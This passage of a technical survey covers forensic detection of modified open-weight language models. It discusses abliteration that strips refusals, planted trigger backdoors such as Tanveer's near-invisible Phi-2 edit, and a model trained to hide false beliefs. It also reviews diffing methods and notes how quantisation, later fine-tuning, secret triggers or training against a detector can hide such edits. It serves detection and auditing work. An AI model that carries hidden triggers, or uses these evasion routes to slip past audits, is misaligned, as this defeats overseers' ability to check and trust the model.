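The absence of a trace is also weak evidence. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) found a change in internal activity after supervised fine-tuning that was larger than the differences between repeated runs, but no such change after reinforcement learning. Its matched comparison of supervised fine-tuning with DPO used adapters, and the paper makes no claims about full fine-tuning.

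### Hurtado's audit

Hurtado's July 2026 audit measures both sides of the ratio on public models. It started from a registry of 273 checkpoints in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, including Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek. Hurtado could fully process 71 of them on a single workstation. A separate model, Qwen3Guard, classified their answers to harmful requests and classed 57 of the models as having lost their refusals. Hurtado excluded the other 14. The comparison group was 37 benign edits: 26 fine-tunes, 9 merges and 2 instruction-tuned models.

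The audit combines two measurements. One is rank-one energy, which Hurtado took from *Watch the Weights*. The other compares the models' internal activity at the last token of each prompt. In the reference model, the difference between the average activity on harmful and harmless prompts gives a direction associated with refusing. Hurtado measures how far apart the two groups of prompts lie along that direction in the suspect model and divides by the same distance in the reference. The ratio is near 1 if the refusals are intact and approaches 0 as they disappear. Hurtado then converts each measurement to standard deviations from its average, reverses the sign of the activity ratio and adds the two.

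AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen model without refusals scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the held-out columns, Hurtado chose the cut-off without one model family and then applied it to that family:

| Measurement | AUROC | Held-out detection rate | Held-out false-positive rate |
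|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one energy | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Internal activity | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Both combined | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

Combining the two measurements works because they tend to fail on different models. The activity ratio uses a single direction, so it can miss an edit that spans several, while rank-one energy flags some benign edits that leave the activity intact.

With so few models, the rates are imprecise. The 95% intervals are 0.81 to 0.96 for detection and 0.03 to 0.22 for false positives. The paper's summary reports only four missed models alongside the held-out results, but that count comes from a cut-off fitted on all the models. The held-out detection rate of 0.90 implies about six misses.

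At the fitted cut-off, the audit wrongly flagged 2 of 9 merges and 3 of 26 fine-tunes. These numbers are far too small to tell whether false positives concentrate in merges, as Hurtado says. Leaving out the 14 models that still refused probably made the task easier, since some of them may be partly successful edits.

The main limitation in inferring the method is that the 57 models may not all be abliterations. Hurtado calls them abliterations in the summary, but the appendix also allows fine-tunes made to remove refusals. A flag is therefore much stronger evidence that a model has lost its refusals than that someone used directional ablation. An owner can also defeat a known detector by training the model against it.

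### Removing refusals or strengthening them

Rank-one energy is the same for ΔW and −ΔW, because it depends only on squared singular values. For the earlier matrix diag(2, 1), removing the first output coordinate gives a difference of diag(−2, 0), and doubling that coordinate gives diag(2, 0). Both differences have a rank-one energy of 100%. If the coordinate promotes refusals, removing it weakens them and doubling it strengthens them.

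Hurtado tested this with a model that had been both abliterated and trained to strengthen its refusals. It refused every harmful request, compared with 12% for a control without that training, and its rank-one energy was still 1.0. This result is less conclusive than it looks, because if Hurtado subtracted the original base, the difference still included the abliteration, which could explain the 1.0 by itself. The argument from the singular values doesn't depend on this experiment.

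The examiner can tell whether an edit shrank or amplified a direction u by comparing the sizes of uᵀW and uᵀW′. The examiner must run the model to learn whether that direction is related to refusals, so the audit needs the activity measurement. None of Hurtado's 37 benign edits strengthened refusals, and Hurtado warns that the false-positive rate is too low for a collection that includes such edits.

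### What a flag is worth when few models are affected

In Hurtado's test, 57 of 94 models had lost their refusals. At the held-out rates, the audit flags about 51 of these and 4 of the 37 benign ones, so about 93% of its flags are correct.

Suppose a platform instead checks 10,000 uploads, of which 2% have lost their refusals:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed | 180 | 20 | 200 |
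| Other uploads | 1,078 | 8,722 | 9,800 |

Now only 180 of 1,258 flags are correct, or about 14%. A flag still multiplies the odds by about 8 (0.90/0.11), but the odds start at 1 to 49 instead of 57 to 37. The share of correct flags would be 38% at the low end of the false-positive rate's interval and 8% at the high end.

The real share of affected uploads is uncertain. Messenger cites Sokhansanj's count of 8,608 Hugging Face repositories with modified safety training. That would be 0.4% of the 2 million public models, and at that rate about 3% of flags would be correct. But the two counts may come from different dates, and many of the 2 million aren't language models. The share is probably higher among variants of popular chat models.

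Hurtado intends a flag to prompt a manual review, which is sensible at these rates. The review needs a different kind of evidence, such as the model's answers to harmful requests, because a second weight test would probably flag many of the same benign models. The audit is better at clearing models. In the example, only 20 of the 8,742 unflagged uploads (0.2%) have lost their refusals.

### Comparing with variants of known origin

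Singular values discard the directions of a weight difference, and the directions contain much of the evidence about training. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, make use of them by comparing an unknown variant with models they trained themselves. Let C be the average weight difference of models trained to comply with harmful requests. Let N be the average for models trained to refuse or to do harmless tasks, with equal weight on each group. They find the non-negative a and b that best fit

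ΔW ≈ a × C + b × N

and use a / (a + b) as the score. This resembles the least-squares method for detecting a merge, except that C and N are typical examples instead of suspected parents.

The test used pairs of models trained on the same prompts in the same order with the same random seed, differing only in whether the answers to harmful prompts complied or refused. The score separated the models trained to comply from those trained to refuse with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.74 for the size of the weight difference and 0.57 for a method based on the singular value decomposition of that difference. Four to eight reference models per type of training were enough, but they must be trained separately for each base model.

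The score is only meaningful for the kinds of training that the references cover. On models backdoored with a hidden trigger phrase, its AUROC was 0.23, so these models mostly scored lower than harmless ones. Adding references trained with the same backdoor raised the AUROC to 0.72. The tests cover only supervised fine-tuning, and Bao and colleagues leave reinforcement learning and multi-stage training to future work.

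In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 adapters for one small Llama model and trained a classifier to separate "healthy" adapters from those trained towards worse behaviour. The classifier made no errors on the test set. But all the healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning and the main harmful groups came from DPO, so it may have learned to recognise DPO rather than the worse behaviour.

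Paul then took a classifier trained on the DPO adapters and tested it on harmful adapters built without training. Its AUROC was 0.00, meaning it scored every one of these as healthier than every DPO adapter. The untrained adapters made the model produce gibberish, so the classifier may not fail this way on untrained adapters that work.

A comparison within DPO is cleaner. Some adapters learned to prefer harmful answers and others to prefer unhelpful ones, and the classifier again separated the two groups perfectly. But the test set had only five adapters, and all the DPO adapters used the same random seed, so they are closer to snapshots of two training runs than to independent examples.

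### Several modifications in a row

If someone fine-tunes Base A and then merges an adapter into it, the examiner sees only the sum:

ΔW = ΔW_fine-tune + ΔW_adapter

When a model is modified in two steps, ΔW is the sum of the two weight changes. That sum is the same in either order, and infinitely many pairs of matrices add up to it, so ΔW alone doesn't reveal how many steps there were, which came first or what each contributed. With the intermediate checkpoint, subtracting the weights before each step from the weights after it gives all three.

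A small training step can be almost invisible in the total weight change. The developers of OLMo 2 1B published a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. According to Altaf, supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by 9.8%, while preference training and reinforcement learning each changed them by less than 0.5%. If the three changes are unrelated, the last two together make up under 0.6% of the squared size of the total change, so an examiner with only the first and last checkpoints would see only the supervised fine-tuning.

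Later fine-tuning can hide an ablation in the same way. A 2% edit followed by an 8.4% fine-tune leaves a rank-one energy of about 5%, which is within the range Altaf measured after ordinary fine-tuning with no edit.

The variant's own weights sometimes show what the last step was even though ΔW doesn't. If the weights still lie exactly on a quantisation grid, nobody trained them after the last rounding. If the edited matrices have no output along a direction, the ablation probably came after any fine-tuning, because further training would usually restore some output there.

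Later steps can also obscure a trace without removing it. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, for example, lowers the rank-one energy of a typical ablation far below Hurtado's cut-off of 0.5. The activity measurement might still detect the edit, but its false-positive rate on quantised models is unknown because Hurtado's benign edits include none. Averaging an ablated variant with its base halves the weight difference but leaves its rank-one energy at 100%. The merged matrices write half as much along the ablated direction as the base's do, so the merge looks like a partial edit.

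### When the label and the weights disagree

In *Gemma 4 E4B*, DreamFast used the Abliterlitics toolkit to compare 23 variants of a smaller Gemma model with their base. One variant, with a claimed "uncensored" lineage, differs from the base in 381 of 719 tensors but complied with 123 of 400 harmful requests, the same number as the base. A second variant differs from the base in the same 381 tensors, by 7.5 times as much on average, and complied with 288 requests.

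Another variant's maker targeted the model's habit of hedging to stay neutral, but the edit is in the same place as a typical refusal edit. The variant differs from the base in 40 tensors, all of them attention output or feed-forward down matrices. Nine other variants changed only these two types of matrix, and each complied with at least 290 requests, while this one complied with 134.

Four variants differ from the base in the same 294 tensors, and DreamFast's weight analysis groups them as full fine-tunes, "not abliterations". But the same page describes one of them as an abliterated model that was later fine-tuned for role-play. That model complied with 382 requests, while two plain fine-tunes in the group complied with 138 and 160. The later training had changed so many tensors that the number of changed tensors no longer revealed the earlier edit.

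Some variants with different names are the same model, or nearly so. In one pair, the weight differences have a cosine of 0.99999 across 345 tensors, and neither uploader credits the other. A detector's test set that contains such copies has fewer independent examples than it appears to. A second pair is identical bit for bit, but DreamFast recorded 397 compliant answers for one and 394 for the other. Because the weights are identical, this difference roughly indicates the noise in the test, not the "different safety at the refusal threshold" to which DreamFast attributes it.

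### How strongly to state a conclusion

An examiner's report can use three grades. A method is *consistent with* the evidence if it could have left the trace. It is *likely* if the trace is much rarer under other methods and the method isn't so uncommon that the look-alikes still outnumber it. It is *excluded* if its arithmetic can't produce the observed weights. For the most common findings, and assuming that the reference is right and the changes are well above rounding error, the grades are:

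| Finding | Consistent with | Likely | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one energy near 100%, no other checks | Ablation; rank-one adapter; edit to one fact or neuron; perhaps narrow full fine-tuning | A concentrated edit of unknown type | Quantisation alone |
| The same, with a shared output direction that the matrices no longer write along | Ablation, alone or as the last step | Directional ablation of unknown purpose | Removal of only part of the direction |
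| Nearly every weight changed along many directions, no quantisation grid | Full fine-tuning; a merge; several steps in a row | Full fine-tuning of the variant or of a model merged into it | One low-rank adapter alone; ablation alone |
| At most 16 distinct values in every block | 4-bit quantisation of the base or of any variant | 4-bit quantisation as the last step | Full fine-tuning after the last rounding |
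| Most large matrices identical to the reference | Any edit confined to the other matrices | A targeted edit | Quantisation of the whole model; full fine-tuning of all layers |

Exclusion is the strongest grade of inference because it doesn't depend on how common each method is. But it usually shows only that a method wasn't the sole change or the last one. For example, a dense difference spanning many directions rules out ablation alone, but someone may have ablated the model before fine-tuning it.

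## What a small average divergence can hide

An examiner who can't tell how someone modified a checkpoint may still want to show that the modification doesn't matter. Suppose the mean KL between Base A and the unlabelled checkpoint, measured at the first token of the answer on 1,000 prompts, is only 0.0045 nats. This suggests that the checkpoint behaves like Base A on average across those prompts, but it could still behave differently on some of them or on prompts that weren't tested.

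### What a small KL guarantees

Pinsker's inequality limits how far a token's probability can have moved at a single position, and the limit also covers groups of tokens. Take an event such as "the first token begins a refusal", which may cover dozens of tokens. Divide the vocabulary into tokens that belong to the event and tokens that don't, and add up each model's probabilities in the two groups. This grouping can lower the KL but never raise it. If the event has probability p under Base A and q under the variant, then the inequality, as stated in *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017), becomes

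KL ≥ 2(p − q)²

If the KL is 0.02 nats, the two models' probabilities for the same event differ by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1. So if Base A begins a refusal with probability 0.95, the variant does so with probability at least 0.85.

The constant 2 in Pinsker's inequality is the best possible. *Pinsker's inequality for adapted total variation* (2025) proves this by comparing a fair coin with a slightly biased one. For example, raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a KL divergence of 0.0204, close to the inequality's minimum of 0.02.

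The limit is tighter for rare events. When the variant's probability q is higher than the base's probability p, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives KL ≥ (p − q)²/(2q). If Base A produces some output with probability 0.001 and the KL is 0.02, the variant's probability can't exceed 0.042, compared with 0.101 under Pinsker's inequality. Solving the KL formula directly gives an exact limit of 0.024, which is still 24 times the original probability. That increase could matter a great deal if the output is dangerous.

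The guarantee also applies to probabilities, not to the text a user sees. Many programs always choose the most probable token. If Base A gives "Yes" a probability of 0.51 and "No" 0.49, and the variant swaps them, the KL is 0.0008 nats, but users of such a program get the opposite answer every time.

### Where the guarantee ends

A mean over many prompts doesn't limit the change on any one of them. Suppose Base A begins a refusal of a certain request with probability 0.99 and the variant does so with probability 0.01. The KL on that prompt is

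0.99 × ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.5 nats

If the models agree on the other 999 prompts, the mean is 0.0045 nats, exactly what the examiner measured. If the answers are 300 tokens long and the models otherwise agree, the reversed refusal adds only 0.000015 nats to the average per token.

KL is never negative, so the mean limits how many of the tested prompts can have changed this much. With a mean of 0.0045, at most one of the 1,000 prompts can have a KL of 4.5. Variant C in the Gemma comparison had a mean of 0.064 over 100 prompts, so at most one of them can have had such a reversal.

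The mean doesn't reflect how the variant behaves on prompts outside the set. If the variant behaves differently on one in 10,000 of the prompts that users send, a random set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of including none of them. If the behaviour depends on a secret phrase, ordinary prompts will almost never trigger it.

Small changes at each token can also add up over a long answer. Suppose that at every position the variant has a 0.1% chance of starting to recommend a certain product, while Base A has a one-in-a-million chance. KL(base‖variant) is about 0.001 nats per token, no more than for a good 8-bit copy. But in a 500-token answer, the variant has a 39% chance of recommending the product at least once. This is consistent with Pinsker's inequality, because the KL for the whole answer is 0.5 nats, which allows an event's probability to differ by up to 0.5 between the two models. At 0.02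 nats per token, that limit reaches 1 after 100 tokens and no longer rules out any difference.

### A planted behaviour with almost no divergence

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes an edit to Phi-2, a language model with 2.78 billion weights, that made it write a fixed short marker in response to a trigger. The edit changed 6,092 weights, about 0.0002% of the total. On eight fixed reference prompts, the mean KL(original‖edited) was 0.000015 nats per token, and the highest average for any one prompt was 0.000044. The two models had the same most probable next token at every position.

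These values are about as small as the numerical error that Yang and colleagues found in FP16, the format Tanveer used for Phi-2. An examiner with only these eight prompts might therefore not be able to tell the edited model from the original.

The result shows that a planted behaviour and a tiny KL can occur together, but it doesn't show that they usually do. Tanveer measured six edited models in the same way:

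| Model | Mean KL (nats per token) | Same most probable token | Planted output appeared | Largest row outlier (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.000015 | 100% | yes | 226 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0.0025 | 98.2% | no | 92 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.124 | 90.8% | no | 96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.133 | 87.3% | yes | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.224 | 83.6% | no | 105 |
| Phi-4-mini | 4.678 | 80% | yes | 28 |

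Only Phi-2 met Tanveer's criterion of a KL below 0.01 on all eight prompts. In the other two models that produced the planted output, the divergence was easy to see. The edit damaged Phi-4-mini so badly that its perplexity on the reference prompts rose from 33 to 10,894. Each edit was tried only once, so we don't know how often an edit would succeed with a KL as low as Phi-2's.

Eight prompts are also very few. If a change affects one prompt in ten, a random set of eight has a 43% chance of missing it. Tanveer measured KL only on the text of the prompts, so the values don't show whether the two models would write the same answers. Tanveer states both limits and doesn't claim that the edited model matches the original on all harmless inputs.

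The Phi-2 edit is easy to find in the weights. The last column of the table shows how far the most-changed row of a matrix stands out from the average row, and Phi-2 has the highest value of the six. Its largest change to a single weight is about 14,000 times the root-mean-square change across the model, compared with about six times for random noise. An examiner who has both sets of weights should subtract one from the other even if the KL is close to zero.

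However, a large outlier doesn't show that anyone planted anything. A harmless fine-tune of Llama-3.2-3B had one at 14 standard deviations, nearly the same as in a backdoored model trained with the same adapter settings.

### Why the first token missed a trigger

In an appendix, *Watch the Weights* describes an attempt to detect a planted trigger from a model's first-token distributions. The model had been trained to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a secret phrase. The researchers used harmless prompts, harmful prompts, and harmful prompts with the phrase added. For each pair of groups, they drew prompts 1,000 times and took the median KL between the first-token distributions.

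The test picked out the model's normal refusals and missed the backdoor. Prompts with the secret phrase had a much smaller KL from the harmless prompts than ordinary harmful prompts did. The model usually began its refusals with "Sorry", but it often began with "Sure" both when it answered harmless questions and when the secret phrase made it comply.

This test compared groups of prompts within one model, so its failure doesn't directly imply that comparing a variant with its base would also fail. Given a harmful request containing the phrase, a clean model would begin with "Sorry" and the poisoned one with "Sure", so the first-token KL between them would be large. But both models refuse when the phrase is absent, and the examiner would have to know the phrase to include it.

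The researchers also compared poisoned models with their base by measuring how much their internal activity differed just before the first token. They set a threshold that about 2% of ordinary prompts exceeded. In the five models tested, 12% to 97% of harmful prompts with the trigger phrase exceeded it, but so did 39% to 85% of those without the phrase. In three models, the prompts without the phrase exceeded it more often. These models had learned to refuse and to obey the trigger in the same training, and the size of the difference couldn't separate the two changes.

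### Side effects on 21,600 stock decisions

Some changes affect many answers, but each too slightly to notice in any single answer. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), a draft by an independent researcher, tested whether directional ablation against refusals alters decisions unrelated to refusing. The study used a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and an abliterated version of each. The same uploader made both abliterated versions.

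Each model read the same analysts' notes and debate about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange and bet on whether its share price would rise or fall. It also had to state its confidence and write one honest sentence against its own decision. Five samples for each of 60 companies in each of 18 weeks gave 5,400 decisions per model. None of the four models refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

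The differences between each abliterated model and its base, with 95% intervals, were:

| Measure | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise, percentage points | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Mean stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1 | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Length of the sentence against the decision, words | +4.0 (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 (7.1 to 7.7) |
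| Words of doubt per 100 words in that sentence | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |
| Decisions with a one-week horizon, percentage points | −0.24 (−0.54 to −0.02) | −42.0 (−46.5 to −37.5) |

The market's rise during most of the period can't explain the extra optimism, because both models in each pair received the same evidence. The gap also appeared in the weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. A general loss of ability is also unlikely to explain it, since every answer was in the required format and the two Qwen models scored the same on every instruction-following check. The abliterated Gemma was somewhat less precise. When asked what would change its mind, it named a concrete price or level in 85% of its answers, compared with 95% for the base.

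Only the extra bets on a rise confirm a prediction that Fafuła registered in advance. A second prediction concerned very low confidence, which hardly occurred in any of the models. The third concerned words of doubt, but Fafuła fixed the word list only after the run. The study covers only one task in Polish and one uploader, whose procedure isn't fully public. It has no control edit, so we can't tell whether removing refusals caused the shift or whether any edit of similar size would have done the same.

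Fafuła doesn't report KL, so the study doesn't show directly that a small KL can hide such a shift. But by Pinsker's inequality, a shift of 12.2 percentage points requires an average KL of at least 2 × 0.122² = 0.030 nats per answer. For 200-token answers, this is 0.00015 nats per token, less than Yang and colleagues measured for either of their 8-bit copies.

The real divergence is probably much higher. The models rarely changed their decision from one sample to the next, so most of the shift must come from cases where the edit reversed a nearly certain decision. If each of these went from 99% to 1%, the reversals alone would add about 0.56 nats per answer, or 0.003 per token, which is still far below the 0.10 to 0.16 of the 4-bit copies. Measuring only the first token would show almost no divergence, because the required format normally begins with the same bracket whatever the decision.

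KL also doesn't show which way a model's behavior moved. The edit slightly lowered Gemma's stated confidence and clearly raised Qwen's, but KL would be positive in both cases. Finding the direction requires measuring the models' decisions directly.

The study's abliterated Gemma came with an outdated chat template, the file that turns a conversation into the text the model reads, which garbled the instructions. Fafuła discarded the affected run and repeated it with the base model's template. If an examiner missed such a fault when measuring KL, the result would partly reflect the difference between the prompts the two models received.

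### Making KL more informative

KL is still a good check for broad damage. Phi-4-mini's KL of 4.678 is an obvious warning, and among the Gemma variants, a higher mean KL tended to go with larger losses on academic questions, though not with compliance with harmful requests. Changing the prompts, the summary statistic and the comparison can also reveal more about the same two models.

The simplest improvement is to use several prompt sets and report each separately. For the unlabelled checkpoint, these might include ordinary chat, harmful requests, code, other languages and the company's intended tasks. A set of cybercrime requests might have exposed Gemma adapter K, which looked closest to the base on harmless prompts. Pooling the sets into one mean would again dilute a large divergence in any one of them. Even many sets are unlikely to contain a secret phrase.

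An examiner who looks at the highest values at individual positions would find the reversed refusal in the example. Tanveer's maximum is the highest average for a prompt, which can hide a large value at a single token. But 1,000 answers of 300 tokens contain 300,000 positions, and even a harmless quantised copy will probably have large values at a few of them. Checking the highest values also won't reveal a change that is small at every position, such as the 0.1% chance of a product recommendation.

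To catch that kind of change, the examiner can have the variant write whole answers and sum the KL over each answer instead of averaging it per token. In the product example, KL(variant‖base) is about 3 nats per 500-token answer, compared with 0.5 for KL(base‖variant). But rewording also adds to the total, so a high total can simply reflect a different writing style. The method also misses any behaviour that doesn't appear in the sampled answers, including behaviour that needs a trigger the prompts don't contain.

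These values are easier to interpret next to the variation between training runs. Tanveer fine-tuned GPT-2 twice on Wikipedia text with the same settings but different random seeds. The KL between the two resulting models averaged 0.057 nats per token, ranging from 0.030 to 0.103 across the prompts, while the KL from the base to a fine-tuned model was 0.862, about 15 times as large. An examiner who knows the training recipe can use it to train a second copy and look for prompts where the variant and the copy differ by much more than two ordinary runs do.

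The examiner of an unlabelled checkpoint usually doesn't know the recipe. Tanveer's baseline is also a single pair of small models, and Tanveer warns against treating it as a noise floor for Phi-2. Even a well-matched baseline shows only whether the amount of change is unusual. In an older record in the same paper, a GPT-2 with a planted output has a KL of 0.926, close to the 0.862 for harmless fine-tuning. The edited Phi-2 has a KL of 0.000015, almost 4,000 times smaller than the difference between the two seeds.

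## Finding out what was changed, not only how much

Suppose Base A, asked whether to buy a certain share, answers "yes" half the time and "no" the other half. One variant answers "yes" with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. Both have a KL(base‖variant) of 0.0204 nats, although the first has become more likely to recommend buying and the second less likely. In the first variant, the log-probability of "yes" rose by 0.18 and that of "no" fell by 0.22. In the second, "yes" fell by 0.22 and "no" rose by 0.18. To find out what was changed, an examiner has to keep these individual differences and look for a pattern in them.

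### Reading the outputs where two models disagree

One option is to use KL only to choose which outputs to read. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, let one model answer prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and ran both models over the answers. They scored each position by

score = KL / (H₁ + H₂)

where H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two next-token distributions, which are high when a model is unsure. At the positions with the highest scores, each model continued the text 20 times, and another language model described how the continuations differed.

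They differed mostly in formatting. In one example, all 20 continuations from a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite opened an equation with two dollar signs, and all 20 from the stable version used one. The formula probably encourages such results. If one model gives a formatting mark a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, KL is 4.5 nats and the score is 40. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, KL and the score are both 0.83. KL is about 5 times as large in the first case as in the second, but the score is 48 times as large, so the search favours habits that a model follows almost every time.

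The choice of models may matter just as much. All the published examples compare these two versions of Gemini, which differ in formatting. The preview put tables in 13.9% of its answers, and the stable version in 0.7%. A pair with a known difference in content would test the search better.

Kempf and colleagues had more success when a language model compared whole answers, a method that requires no probabilities. Two models answered the same 1,000 prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between each pair of answers. Software grouped similar differences, and Gemini summarised each group as a claim about one of the models. The researchers then tested the claims on 500 new prompts.

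One test pair was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a copy trained on risky financial advice. The comparison correctly found that the copy gives harmful advice. This claim applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts, but on those it always identified the right model. The comparison also showed that the copy writes much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens against 496 for the original. A rival method used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. It was about as accurate overall but missed the change in length and tended to describe small details. For the Gemini pair, for example, it reported more vertical bars and hyphens where the language model reported more tables.

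Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. The model does this when asked what to wear to a wedding, for instance, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring the assumption out. Each model answered those 57 prompts 200 times, and the assumption appeared in under 7% of the answers from the variant and under 7% of those from its base. A better way of comparing answers wouldn't have helped much, because the answers hardly differed in this respect.

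### Subtracting the scores token by token

A behaviour that rarely appears in sampled text can still shift the scores of unlikely tokens. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such shifts on ordinary web text. At each position, they subtract the base's raw score z from the variant's for every token v in the vocabulary:

Δ_v = z_v(variant) − z_v(base)

They recommend using the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 positions. For each position, they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then count how many lists each token appears on. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a token would appear on about 0.07% of the lists by chance. In a Qwen model that had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences that never mentioned animals, "cats" appeared on 11.7% of the lists.

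Counting the positions where a token's score rose can detect changes that barely affect KL, because the count gives likely and unlikely tokens equal weight. In a Qwen3-1.7B model trained on false facts about baking, the score of "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average, which multiplies a small probability by about 19. If "cake" had a probability of one in a million and no other score changed, the KL would be 0.000015 nats, the same as for Tanveer's edited Phi-2. Using each token's mean or median shift instead of the count gave noisy results or none.

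The most demanding test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models (models that grade answers during training) and then to hide them. Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "AI" was on 61% of the lists, "Kotlin" (a programming language) on 15% and "chocolate" on 12.5%. "Chocolate" matches the belief that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate even where it makes no sense. Different texts revealed different beliefs. The lists from multilingual texts, for example, contained many colour words, which match a belief about colour words in Spanish answers.

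Matching tokens to beliefs is much easier when you already have the list of beliefs. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know to ask about Kotlin code, but wouldn't know the belief itself, which is that reward models penalise nullable types, a feature of the language. Some matches are also loose, such as "Math" for the belief that reward models favour answers that reassure people who find mathematics difficult. The top tokens also included the common words "for", "in" and "and". Researchers could test how useful the token lists are by giving them to auditors who haven't seen the beliefs.

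### Separating several topics

If a variant has learned several things, a single list of tokens mixes them together. Kocher and colleagues separate them with non-negative matrix factorisation. They build a matrix M with one row per position and one column per token, containing the score increases of the top 100 tokens and zeros elsewhere. They then look for two smaller matrices without negative entries whose product is close to M:

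M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a topic, a group of tokens whose scores tend to rise together, and each row of W gives each topic's strength at one position. Suppose the columns of M stand for "cake", "oven" and "script", and its rows are (4, 2, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Two topics, (2, 1, 0) for baking and (0, 0, 1) for code, reproduce M exactly when the rows of W are (2, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3).

They tried this on a model trained on false facts about baking and about comments in Python code, and asked for five topics. One consisted of words for baking and cooking in English and Chinese. Another was mostly about code, though it included "Cake". A third contained fragments of capitalised words, which came from the headings of the training documents. The last two grouped word endings and words with the same capitalisation. Only two of the five topics matched the subjects of the false facts, and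 someone who didn't already know those subjects would have had to guess how many topics to ask for and which ones mattered.

### Differences in internal activity

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compare the models' internal activations instead of their scores. They run both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts, subtract the base model's middle-layer activations from the variant's, and average the differences across texts at each of the first five token positions. They then identify the tokens each average difference promotes, or add the difference to the variant's activations as it writes. When they added it to a model trained on risky financial advice, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by praising high-growth stocks.

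To measure how informative these results are, they gave them to GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 variants had learned. It could also put questions to the variant and its base. A second language model graded its conclusions from 1 to 5:

| What GPT-5 had | Questions allowed | Broad objective found (grade 2 or more) | Specific details found (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
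| Activity differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The topic also still shows up when the wrong model is used as the reference. In one test, the researchers subtracted the pretrained model instead of the chat model that the variant came from, and GPT-5's grades didn't change significantly.

They suspect that the variants overfit. If all the training texts are about cakes, a model can lower its loss by favouring that topic in every context. To test this, they took the average difference in activity between the variant and the base, and replaced the variant's activity along that direction with the base's. The variant then predicted its training texts less well and, in two of the three models tested, predicted ordinary text better.

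If this explanation is right, more varied training should weaken the trace, and it did when the researchers added ordinary web text to 40,000 training documents about a false fact. Adding 4,000 texts made the topic much harder to read from the trace, and with 40,000 added, GPT-5's average grade never exceeded 2. The added text had little downside in two of the models, but a small Llama model also learned the false facts less well.

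Kocher and colleagues repeated the dilution test with the baking model, using mixes that ranged from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text as baking text. Their token counts included more relevant words than the activity differences did, and the agent that used the counts got better grades. But they converted the activity differences to tokens with the model's last matrix, and Minder and colleagues report that a different conversion works better, so the advantage of token counts may be smaller than it looks. Dilution also often raised the scores of pornographic words, which could easily mislead an examiner about the purpose of the training.

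### Finding out what a weight direction responds to

The directions of a weight difference, which rank-one energy ignores, can show which inputs the change affects. *Watch the Weights* presents WeightWatch, which takes the 20 strongest output directions of ΔW from the attention output matrix and the feed-forward down matrix in each layer. For Qwen2.5-7B, this gives 1,120 directions. While the variant processes ordinary conversations, WeightWatch records the lowest and highest cosine between the variant's activations and each direction. It flags any input whose cosine falls outside the range for a direction, then widens that range to include it.

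False alarms become rarer as the software processes more inputs. If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the latest has a 1/n chance of producing the highest cosine so far in a given direction and the same chance of producing the lowest. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,120 directions, this limit falls to 1% after 224,000 inputs, but the rate can be much lower because an unusual input often produces extreme cosines in several directions at once.

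The researchers tested WeightWatch on models with planted triggers that switch off refusals, and on models that other developers had trained to forget a subject:

| Modification | Relevant cases flagged | False positives on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger planted with an adapter, four types | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Trigger planted with an adapter, fifth type | 67% | 0.2% |
| Trigger planted by full fine-tuning, three types | 93–100% | 0.6% |
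| Trigger planted by poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Forgetting dangerous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.7% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

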